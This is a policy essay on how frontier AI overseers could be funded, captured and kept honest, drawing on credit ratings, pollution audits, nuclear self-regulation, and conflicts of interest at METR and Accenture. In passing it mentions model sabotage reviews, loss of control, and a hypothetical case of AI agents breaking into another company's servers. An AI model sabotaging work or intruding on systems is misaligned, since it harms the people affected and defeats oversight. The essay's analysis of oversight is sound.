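Credit ratings are a well-known warning about letting companies pay for their own assessment. Until the 1970s, American rating agencies charged investors who wanted to know how safe a bond was. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings of the same bonds by Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which made this change four years after Moody's. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard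 & Poor's changed too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The consequences were much worse for mortgage securities, where a few large banks brought the agencies much repeat business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006. Falling house prices and bad statistical models also contributed, so payment by issuers does not explain all the downgrades.

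Competition does not seem to have improved credit ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in the corporate bond market. In industries where Fitch gained more business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This is a serious problem for any regulatory market in which developers choose their regulator, because developers would often want a good grade, as the rating agencies' customers did.

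Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In a randomised trial of 473 factories, about half kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

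Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

This is unusually strong evidence that changing the checker's incentives can change what the checked company does. But the researchers introduced several reforms together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Central payment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's behavior, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model would deceive its users,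 and a government that paid for accuracy would first have to decide who was right.

There are far fewer frontier AI companies than factories in Gujarat, so a central fund would be easier to run. A government could collect fees from developers, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. California's laws forbid payment that depends on the result, but they don't go this far, so a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor it finds too strict.

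An industry can sometimes check itself well, as nuclear power has in the United States. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site, and gives the site a confidential grade. The institute shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities, so an executive with a bad plant has to face peers who know about it. A poor grade can also make insurance more expensive.

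The utilities paid for all this, but they had good reasons to want honest inspections. As Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry. Most utilities also had a local monopoly at that time, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant improve. AI developers share some of the first incentive, since a catastrophe could bring severe regulation for all of them. But they compete directly, and an inspector from a rival company would learn highly valuable commercial information.

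Peer pressure also worked better with a government agency behind it. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's directors plainly that management had failed, and the top executives soon left. The institute's inspectors had seen much of the problem, but the company took them more seriously after the regulator closed the plant.

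### States and the federal government

The American states already provide some competition between regulators. Illinois requires audits, New York has assigned oversight to its financial regulator, and California has begun with rules for auditors. In a few years, people should be able to see which approach revealed more and what it cost. Developers cannot easily choose their regulator, because they want customers in all three states and must obey all three laws. Competition between states is therefore less likely to reward leniency than competition between private regulators.

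It also means that developers pay for every difference between the rules, including differences that make no one safer, such as having to file the same incident report in three formats. Regulators can avoid some of this waste and still keep their different rules. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already commissioned to satisfy similar requirements. Ball's private bodies would operate across state lines to avoid the same waste, although he would prefer a federal law.

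Preemption would replace this variety with a single federal standard, and its effect depends on whether that standard is a minimum or a maximum. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. If that were a minimum standard, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline and annual audits. If it were a maximum, Illinois would lose both, and nobody would find out whether they worked. The White House's request for a light national standard points towards a maximum, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act towards a minimum. The dispute over Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI legislation also involves preemption.

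Developers have a reasonable case for a single standard where state laws contradict each other, for example if one state required them to publish a test result that another required them to keep secret. The case is weaker where one state is just stricter than the others, since a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the rest. A strict state can still impose a bad rule on the whole country, but Congress could override that rule.

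A federal maximum would also do more harm if it took effect before a federal overseer was ready. If Congress displaced state laws at once and the new federal office took two years to hire staff, developers would have less oversight during those years than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal office could enforce its replacement.

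## How overseers are captured and what reduces it

Companies can capture a federal agency, a private regulator or a small office that only hands out grants, and they seldom need to bribe anyone. A broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, includes any process through which "special interests affect state intervention", so a campaign group or a politician could also capture an overseer. But that definition also covers a developer that sends officials an accurate warning. To call something capture in the narrower sense, one has to know how the influence worked and whether the public ended up worse off.

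### How companies and politicians gain influence

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot to gain organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little to lose. Suppose a rule would earn five developers $100 million each and cost 100 million customers $6 each. Customers would lose $100 million more in total than developers would gain. Each developer would still gladly pay lobbyists to get the rule, because hardly any customers would take the time to oppose it over $6.

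Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete. In AI, Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critique of Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, notes that OpenAI's global affairs team grew from three people to 35 in 18 months. Stigler's theory is less helpful when large companies want different things. Meta and Anthropic both have much at stake in rules on open models, and the theory does not predict which will win.

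**Information.** Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* points out that in technology those experts often work for the dominant companies. Even an expert outsider can depend on the developer for information. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of its own teams. Despite this generous access, METR still had to assume on many points that Anthropic was answering in good faith. It thought its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

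Formal consultations have a similar problem. Jason and Susan Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted but did not do the same for others. This suggests that opening a consultation to everyone does not give everyone equal influence, though it does not prove capture, because businesses may have had better evidence.

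**Later jobs.** An official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it. The higher pay at AI companies makes this a serious concern. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit.

**Funding.** FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis modelled his proposed body, had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms, according to Tech Trenches. The law professor Andrew Tuch reviewed all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it punished only 18 investment bankers. None of those cases concerned advice on a public merger or a registered offering, and Tuch concluded that self-regulation had failed in investment banking. The small number of cases could also mean that most bankers behaved well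 or that another agency handled the misconduct, but it would be surprising if nobody broke a rule on a public merger in six years that included a financial crisis.

An overseer is at greater risk of capture when it depends on one large payer. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, in the years before that bank collapsed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the regulator in 2010. If five frontier developers of equal size funded an AI overseer, each would provide 20% of its income.

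**Shared outlook.** Officials who have the same training, friends and worries as a developer's staff may come to share its view of the public interest without receiving any favour. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that technology companies strongly influence which AI risks people study, and that addiction and the loss of human skills have received too little attention as a result. This form of capture is the hardest to detect, because a regulator and a developer may agree that biological weapons are the main danger either because they attend the same conferences or because the evidence points that way.

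Accounts of capture that focus on industry leave out politicians. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit by threatening a company with a harmful rule and then dropping the threat in return for support. An AI overseer with the power to halt a model would make such a threat believable. Critics of the June shutdown of Anthropic's models suspected something like this, although nobody has proved it.

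Politicians may also have reasons to protect a developer. The American Conservative warns that as the government uses AI more widely, including in the military, officials will become reluctant to let their suppliers suffer setbacks. Tech Trenches mentions reported talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI. If the government owned 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety order that reduced the developer's value by a tenth would cost taxpayers $5 billion. The minister responsible might then want a lenient overseer even without any lobbying.

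### What it costs to keep an official honest

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed regulatory capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress decides how much to pay a regulated company but does not know whether its costs are high or low. An agency sometimes finds out. A low-cost company wants the agency to keep quiet so that Congress will pay it as if its costs were high. The agency can report what it knows, or claim to have found nothing in return for a favour from the company.

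The same reasoning applies to an official who discovers that a new model can help people break into hospital networks. Suppose the developer would earn $100 million more if nobody else found out, because it could release the model without delay or repairs. It would be willing to spend up to that amount on the official's silence. It cannot simply hand over cash, and legal favours, such as inventing a well-paid job for a former official, cost the developer far more than they are worth to the official. If the official receives 20 cents of benefit for each dollar the developer spends, the official can gain up to $20 million by staying silent.

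Let *S* be the developer's stake in silence, *k* the part of each dollar that reaches the official, and *r* everything the official gains by reporting, including promotion and reputation. The official has no financial reason to stay silent if

*r* ≥ *k* × *S*.

Here the right-hand side is 0.2 × $100 million, or $20 million, and no government would pay an inspector that much for one report. The alternative is to reduce the value of the inspector's silence.

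| Change | Developer's stake in the official's silence | Share that reaches the official | Most that silence can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | $100 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Bad news costs the developer less | $40 million | 20% | $8 million |
| Favours are harder to deliver | $100 million | 5% | $5 million |
| A second observer has a 50% chance of reporting the same fault | $50 million | 20% | $10 million |
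| All three changes together | $20 million | 5% | $1 million |

The effects of the three changes multiply, so several moderate safeguards can do more than a single severe one. Together, the changes reduce the necessary reward from $20 million to $1 million. A public service career that rewards good inspectors with promotion and a strong reputation might be worth close to that.

A second observer helps because the developer gains little by silencing one person if another will probably report the fault anyway. The observer could be another agency, an outside evaluator or an employee with legal protection. America's Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases they help to bring. But the second observer has to be independent. If both observers rely on the same test, or both hope to work for the same developer, both will often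 stay silent.

Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it, which is reasonable for a company's accounts. An AI evaluation leaves more room for judgement, so a large reward for bad news could encourage officials to report faults that do not exist. Paying them only when a second team confirms the finding would reduce this danger, but confirmation would take time.

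Their model also offers good support for a limited overseer. When Congress expects capture, it does best to accept a less efficient contract that gives the company less to hide. Similarly, an AI overseer with weaker powers would give developers less reason to buy its silence. But a government can weaken those powers in two ways. It can replace an indefinite halt with a 30-day delay for repairs, which keeps the public safe at a lower cost to the developer. Or it can take away all power to act on the fault, which removes any reason to bribe the official but leaves the hospitals as exposed as a successful bribe would.

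### How common capture is

Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry tries to influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned the capture of academic research. Nine said companies control what information officials get. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

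These are counts of what informed people believe, and 17 interviews cannot show how often the companies succeeded. The study also predates almost all the laws discussed here. It is still a useful reminder that capture can take the form of an overseer that benefits companies by doing very little, as well as burdensome rules that keep out small competitors.

The evidence about regulators' later jobs is better, but mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues, in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the lawyers' hopes of a private job seem to have made them tougher, perhaps because winning strong cases showed employers how skilled they were. There were some signs of leniency in parts of the sample. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied more than 35,000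 current and former American bank regulators and found that more moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict. This also suggests that banks were paying for expertise rather than rewarding past favours.

By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms they might have hoped to join, and the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

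The difference may lie in who does the hiring. An SEC lawyer often moves to a law firm that defends companies against the SEC and wants someone who knows how to win. A patent examiner may move to a company whose applications he decided. AI evaluators are more like the examiner, because their obvious private employer is a frontier developer. But a developer serious about safety might prefer to hire the evaluator who found the most faults in its models. An agency could learn whether developers favor lenient or rigorous evaluators by checking whether evaluators who later joined a developer had been unusually easy on it.

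People allege capture much more often than they prove it. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof. An accuser must explain what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended and caused the shift. They complain that many accusers skip some of these steps and treat any policy that helps an industry as proof.

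New York's AI law shows how hard it is to establish capture. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protection, and developers probably welcomed their removal. But calling this capture would require good evidence that the audits would have done more good than harm and that they were removed because developers lobbied against them. The governor might instead have thought the audits too expensive.

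### The allegations against METR and Accenture

Amodei's promise in September to admit outside evaluators soon led to accusations that those evaluators were not really outsiders. In the most widely read, on 14 September, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depended on a foundation whose wealth came largely from Anthropic shares. David Sacks also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

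The shares are real, although Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify Bass's account. It cites Forbes reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had put an Anthropic stake in a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation, with "no personal benefit" to them.

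The link from the shares to METR is much weaker. Bass says the money reaches METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and related organisations. One of these is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose chief executive said the shares had not literally gone to it. The American Conservative states that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. METR's published list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI, but not Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving or Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later separated, so the claim may once have been closer to the truth.

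METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Developers still give METR free use of their models, which it describes as significant, and they could withdraw that access.

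METR's published list of funders does not rule out indirect support from the foundation. It ends with "many others", and some of the money arrives through pooled funds that combine gifts from several donors. Staff also classify information about funding and relationships with developers at one of six levels of secrecy, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* is a better model. It gives the date and size of every grant of at least $70,000 to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can therefore see how large that potential conflict of interest is, which they cannot do with METR.

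Even if METR did receive some of the money, the disclosure calculation implies that the accusation would hold only if the foundation used its grants to reward METR for silence or punish it for a critical report. The foundation has a large stake in Anthropic's success, but nobody has produced evidence that it has used its grants this way. METR has also published findings about the weaknesses of its own reviews, which is hard to explain if its job is to make Anthropic look safe.

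The personal connections are better documented. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of Dario Amodei. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) cites a New York Post report that Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, once shared a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The Blaze infers that METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, make fraud and corruption more likely, but gives no example of either.

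METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it has shared a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally not be allowed to audit it, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. This is the strongest criticism because it doesn't depend on hidden payments. But few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them know each other, so applying accountants' rules strictly might leave almost nobody to do the work. A sensible compromise would be to bar evaluators with close personal ties to Anthropic from assessing Anthropic but let them assess other developers.

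Anthropic's other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest, which has attracted less attention. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The amount is not public. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, which The American Conservative misreported as a $1 billion fee.

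Accenture also sells Anthropic's products, and a bad report on Claude could hurt that business. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reported in March that Accenture expected its work with a group of partners including Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double over the coming year.

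On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator to be "meaningfully independent". The table applies these conditions to both organisations, using public records.

| Condition | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs it | Appears to meet it | Appears to meet it |
| It has no other significant commercial business with frontier developers | Appears to meet it, though it uses their models free of charge | Appears to fail |
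| It accepts no payment that depends on its findings | Meets it by its own account, since it takes no payment for risk assessments | No sign of such a payment, but the contract is not public |

Accenture could answer that Anthropic accounts for a small part of its revenue, which was $18 billion in a single quarter. Its evaluators work in a specialist unit, Faculty, which could have separate managers and bonuses. Those protections would be useful if Accenture published them. Accepting payment can also be a respectable choice, since refusing it altogether, as METR does, leaves an evaluator dependent on donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in more established industries, under a clear policy on conflicts of interest.

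### Safeguards

**A levy fixed by formula** can let developers pay for oversight without giving them much control over it. Suppose an overseer needs $100 million a year and a law divides the cost among five developers in proportion to their revenue. If one closes after an unfavourable decision, the other four pay its share, so the overseer loses no funding by being strict. If the overseer instead charged $5 million for each review, it would lose money whenever a developer cancelled a model.

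Even with the formula, politicians can still cut an overseer's budget or change the law. Setting the total budget for five years at a time would help but also make it harder to punish an overseer that wasted the money. Tech Trenches proposes relying entirely on public money instead. That would protect the overseer from developers but leave it more exposed to the government in power.

**Cooling-off periods** stop an official from taking a job with a company for some time after overseeing it. They make it harder for a developer to deliver favours, because it cannot easily promise a job two years in advance. But they also discourage recruits. An evaluator who earns $250,000 a year from the government and could earn $1 million from a developer would lose $1.5 million through a two-year ban. A ban that covered only the developers the evaluator had personally assessed would cost much less and still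 prevent the most suspicious moves. California's new law on auditors has no cooling-off period after an audit ends, although one would be a fairly cheap safeguard.

**Published reasons** let outsiders compare how an overseer treats different companies. They are especially useful against political interference, because an official who wants to punish a company over a quarrel has to find an explanation that would also apply to its rivals. Some reasons would help attackers, so officials would need to keep those secret and show them only to a court or a legislative committee. Tech Trenches also proposes putting the method for setting thresholds, the timetable for updating them and the conflict-of-interest rules into law or public rulemaking. That makes it harder to secretly favour a company, but it also slows necessary changes.

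**Public-interest seats** put people who do not work for developers on the overseer's board. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve some of these seats for public interest organisations and allied governments. The main weakness they describe is "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities. Critics worry about this at FINRA, even though its public governors outnumber those from the industry. Public members may also depend on the industry to explain technical questions. Many American states fund an office that argues for consumers when electricity companies want to raise prices. A similar office for AI, with its own technical staff, would probably be more useful than a few unpaid board members.

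**Rotation** limits how long an evaluator stays with one developer. The best evidence for it comes from American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) studied banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn on a fixed legal schedule, so neither could choose the healthier banks. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The study found no evidence that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for private-sector jobs. Their leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy.

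Alternating between two agencies therefore revealed a difference that a single agency would probably have missed. For AI, METR and a government institute could take turns leading the review of each developer. Rotating individuals is less efficient. If an evaluator needs a year to understand a developer and has to leave after three, they spend a third of their time learning. With only six METR employees at Anthropic, it would make sense to replace two each year instead of all six at once.

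### Whether a narrow mandate prevents capture

A body limited to preventing collusion and funding shared goods would have fewer favours to give, as supporters of the limit argue. It could not rush a licence through or ignore a failed safety test, so developers would have no reason to pay for either. But its decisions about collusion and funding would still be worth influencing.

A funder decides which tests get built and who builds them. A developer could press for tests its models already pass, or for research it would otherwise have to pay for itself. Universities and nonprofits that depend on grants could also capture a funder by persuading it to continue a programme that no longer produces anything useful. The harm is usually limited to wasted money, unless the captured funder also leaves a serious danger untested.

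Capturing a competition enforcer could be worth far more, even though it has fewer powers. If the enforcer can exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law, it can let the whole industry restrict its output. Suppose such an exemption is worth $10 billion to the developers together. At the earlier figure of 20 cents on the dollar, their favours could be worth up to $2 billion to the officials. In the earlier example, by contrast, waiting for a 90-day review cost a large developer $60 million, so favours in return for avoiding the wait would be worth at most $12 million to an official.

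An industry-wide exemption also puts rival developers on the same side. OpenAI has good reason to complain if an agency approves Anthropic's model unusually quickly, but neither company will object if the agency lets both slow down. The losers are customers, outsiders hoping for protection that the agreement may not provide, and perhaps a newcomer that the agreement keeps behind. This is an especially severe case of Stigler's problem, in which a concentrated industry faces a scattered public.

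The American Conservative cites the National Recovery Administration as a precedent. In 1933 Congress, hoping to end the Depression, let industries write codes of "fair competition" and exempted them from antitrust law. Many industries used the codes to keep prices high, until the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935. The magazine also describes how nineteenth-century railways lobbied for a law requiring them to publish their rates. The law let each railway check that its rivals were not secretly offering discounts, although it sounded like a protection for customers.

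The railways are the more worrying comparison for AI, because evaluators inside each developer could do the same job for a pacing agreement by confirming that nobody was secretly training a better model. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether the agreement protected the public or only profits. Letting evaluators report dangers and broken commitments to the overseer, but barring them from sharing release dates or training plans with rivals, would keep much of the safety benefit and make a purely commercial cartel harder to run.

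A narrow mandate could itself result from capture. Daniel Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens or removes regulation, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried most about something close to this. Developers that wanted to avoid inspection could sincerely praise a small body that supports research and never examines their models. Their support would not show that the small body was a mistake, just as Anthropic's support for stronger oversight does not show that stronger oversight would be a mistake.

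The risk of capture therefore depends less on the size of the mandate than on how much each decision is worth, how much discretion officials have, and whether someone who would lose by a favour can find out about it. Existing competition law offers a useful model for disclosure. When the Justice Department answers a request for a business review letter, it publishes both the request and the reply, so a customer or a small rival can read what the companies asked for and challenge the agreement in court.

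## Widening or ending powers as evidence changes

A legislature can let an oversight body's powers change as evidence changes. It can pay for expertise and pass the necessary laws now, but have the strongest powers take effect only if the danger becomes clearer. It can also have powers expire unless someone shows they are still needed. This approach falls between creating a body that only prevents collusion and funds shared goods and creating one that licenses every frontier model from the start.

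### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that a competent agency takes years to build. The last assumption matters most, because a government that could hire skilled evaluators in a week could safely wait until it needed them.

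Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, although they agree that governments often regulate new technology badly. They think excessive rules on nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be allowed to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear fission, governments will intervene whatever free-market economists advise, and those that have not prepared will probably do so clumsily. Leaving AI alone therefore makes sense only if it never becomes that powerful.

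Winter and Bullock also oppose imposing strict rules now. If developers had to prove that a model was harmless before building it, they could not build transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock expect that delay to do more harm than good, since most new technologies have benefited society in the long run.

They also doubt that officials can predict what rules will be needed. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. The $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have aged as badly as the bill's computing threshold. A few months after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Bad rules can be difficult to change, because regulation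 tends to be "stickier" than people expect.

Winter and Bullock would start with confidential reports to a federal agency, audits, whistleblower protection and more government testing. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They would spend almost any amount of public money on this preparation, but they expect it to be a very small burden on developers. They say that under a federal reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of preparing what goes in the email, though developers already do much of that work for themselves.

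Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. They give the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example. But an agency full of experts cannot stop a dangerous model without legal authority, and Congress may be slow to grant it after a warning. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. A government that wants to respond quickly would have to write the stronger powers into law beforehand and specify when they begin.

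### How powers can begin and end

The table gives invented examples of five ways to do this.

| Tool | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Licensing begins when a model can attack a hospital network without human help | A public testing institute |
| Incident trigger | Inspections begin at every large developer after one developer's agents break into another company's servers | The agency that receives incident reports |
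| Scheduled review | Every two years, the overseer publishes how many models it held back, how many proved dangerous and what the delays cost | The legislature, which can change the law in response |
| Sunset clause | The licensing law ends after five years | The legislature, which must vote to keep it |
| Expiring emergency power | An order to halt a model ends after 30 days | A judge, who must approve any extension |

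Winter and Bullock call rules with triggers "if-then commitments". A capability trigger can work before anyone is hurt, but only if the test is good. An incident trigger relies on something that has already happened, so it is easier to defend in court and more likely to be late. The wording also matters, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have set off the trigger in the table but not one that required $1 billion of damage.

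Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models count as frontier models, because an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can. Agency officials are less accountable to voters, so they would limit this authority and have elected politicians oversee it. Under Hassabis's proposed standards body, voluntary tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable.

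An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the official who holds it can renew it alone. Under America's National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. An order to halt an AI model should therefore need a judge's approval to continue, as in the table.

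Sunset clauses can also end a useful power because legislators cannot agree to renew it. A review shortly before the expiry date would at least give them recent evidence. The review should include models the overseer approved that later caused harm, since an overseer that reported only on its refusals could hide its worst mistakes.

### Three policies compared

Suppose there is a 20% chance that frontier AI poses a severe risk. A government could grant broad powers now, keep its powers minimal, or build reserve capacity, meaning the staff, information and legal authority to use broad powers after a warning. Broad powers impose a burden of 10, in arbitrary units, and limit the harm from a severe risk to 10. Without them, the harm is 100. Reserve capacity imposes a burden of 2, plus the 10 for broad powers only if the government uses them.

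| Policy | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Broad powers now | 10 + 0.2 × 10 | 12 |
| Minimal powers | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| Reserve capacity, with warnings in 80% of severe cases | 2 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) | 9.2 |
| Reserve capacity, with warnings in 40% of severe cases | 2 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100) | 15.6 |

The 20 in the last two rows is the cost of the powers plus the remaining harm. If *w* is the share of severe cases that give a usable warning, the expected total for reserve capacity is 22 − 16*w*. That total is lower than the total for acting now (12) only when *w* is above 62.5%, and lower than the total for minimal powers (20) whenever *w* is above 12.5%.

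All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a good estimate of *w*, which probably differs between dangers. Ordinary tests reveal a model's ability to find software flaws, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, but the first clear sign that a model can help terrorists make a pathogen could be an outbreak.

The best policy also depends on how likely the severe risk is. If warnings occur in 80% of severe cases, reserve capacity is the cheapest policy when the chance of severe risk is between about 3% and 31%. Even preparation is not worth the money below that range, while the government should act at once above it. Someone whose estimate rose from 20% to 40% would have good reason to switch from reserve capacity to broad powers, even if their general view of regulation had not changed.

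### How Amodei's proposals changed

Amodei has made a similar switch. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that the form the dangers would take was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could use later.

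By June 2026 Amodei thought that evidence had arrived, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He wanted a regulator like the one for aviation. Models above a computing threshold would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He thought even stronger measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he considered it too early to propose them.

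Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Less than six months later, Amodei asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
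2. The government, or organisations it licensed, would test frontier models. It could block their training and internal use as well as their release.
3. Every frontier developer would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law would limit how fast the whole industry's models become more capable.

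The power to block training is the largest change from Amodei's June proposal, which concerned releases. It also goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic sent to Congress, which allows halts only for near-term catastrophes. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

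The speed limit, the wait of 60 to 90 days mentioned earlier, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that an agency could extend the wait. People would have that time to study the new model before it helped build the next one.

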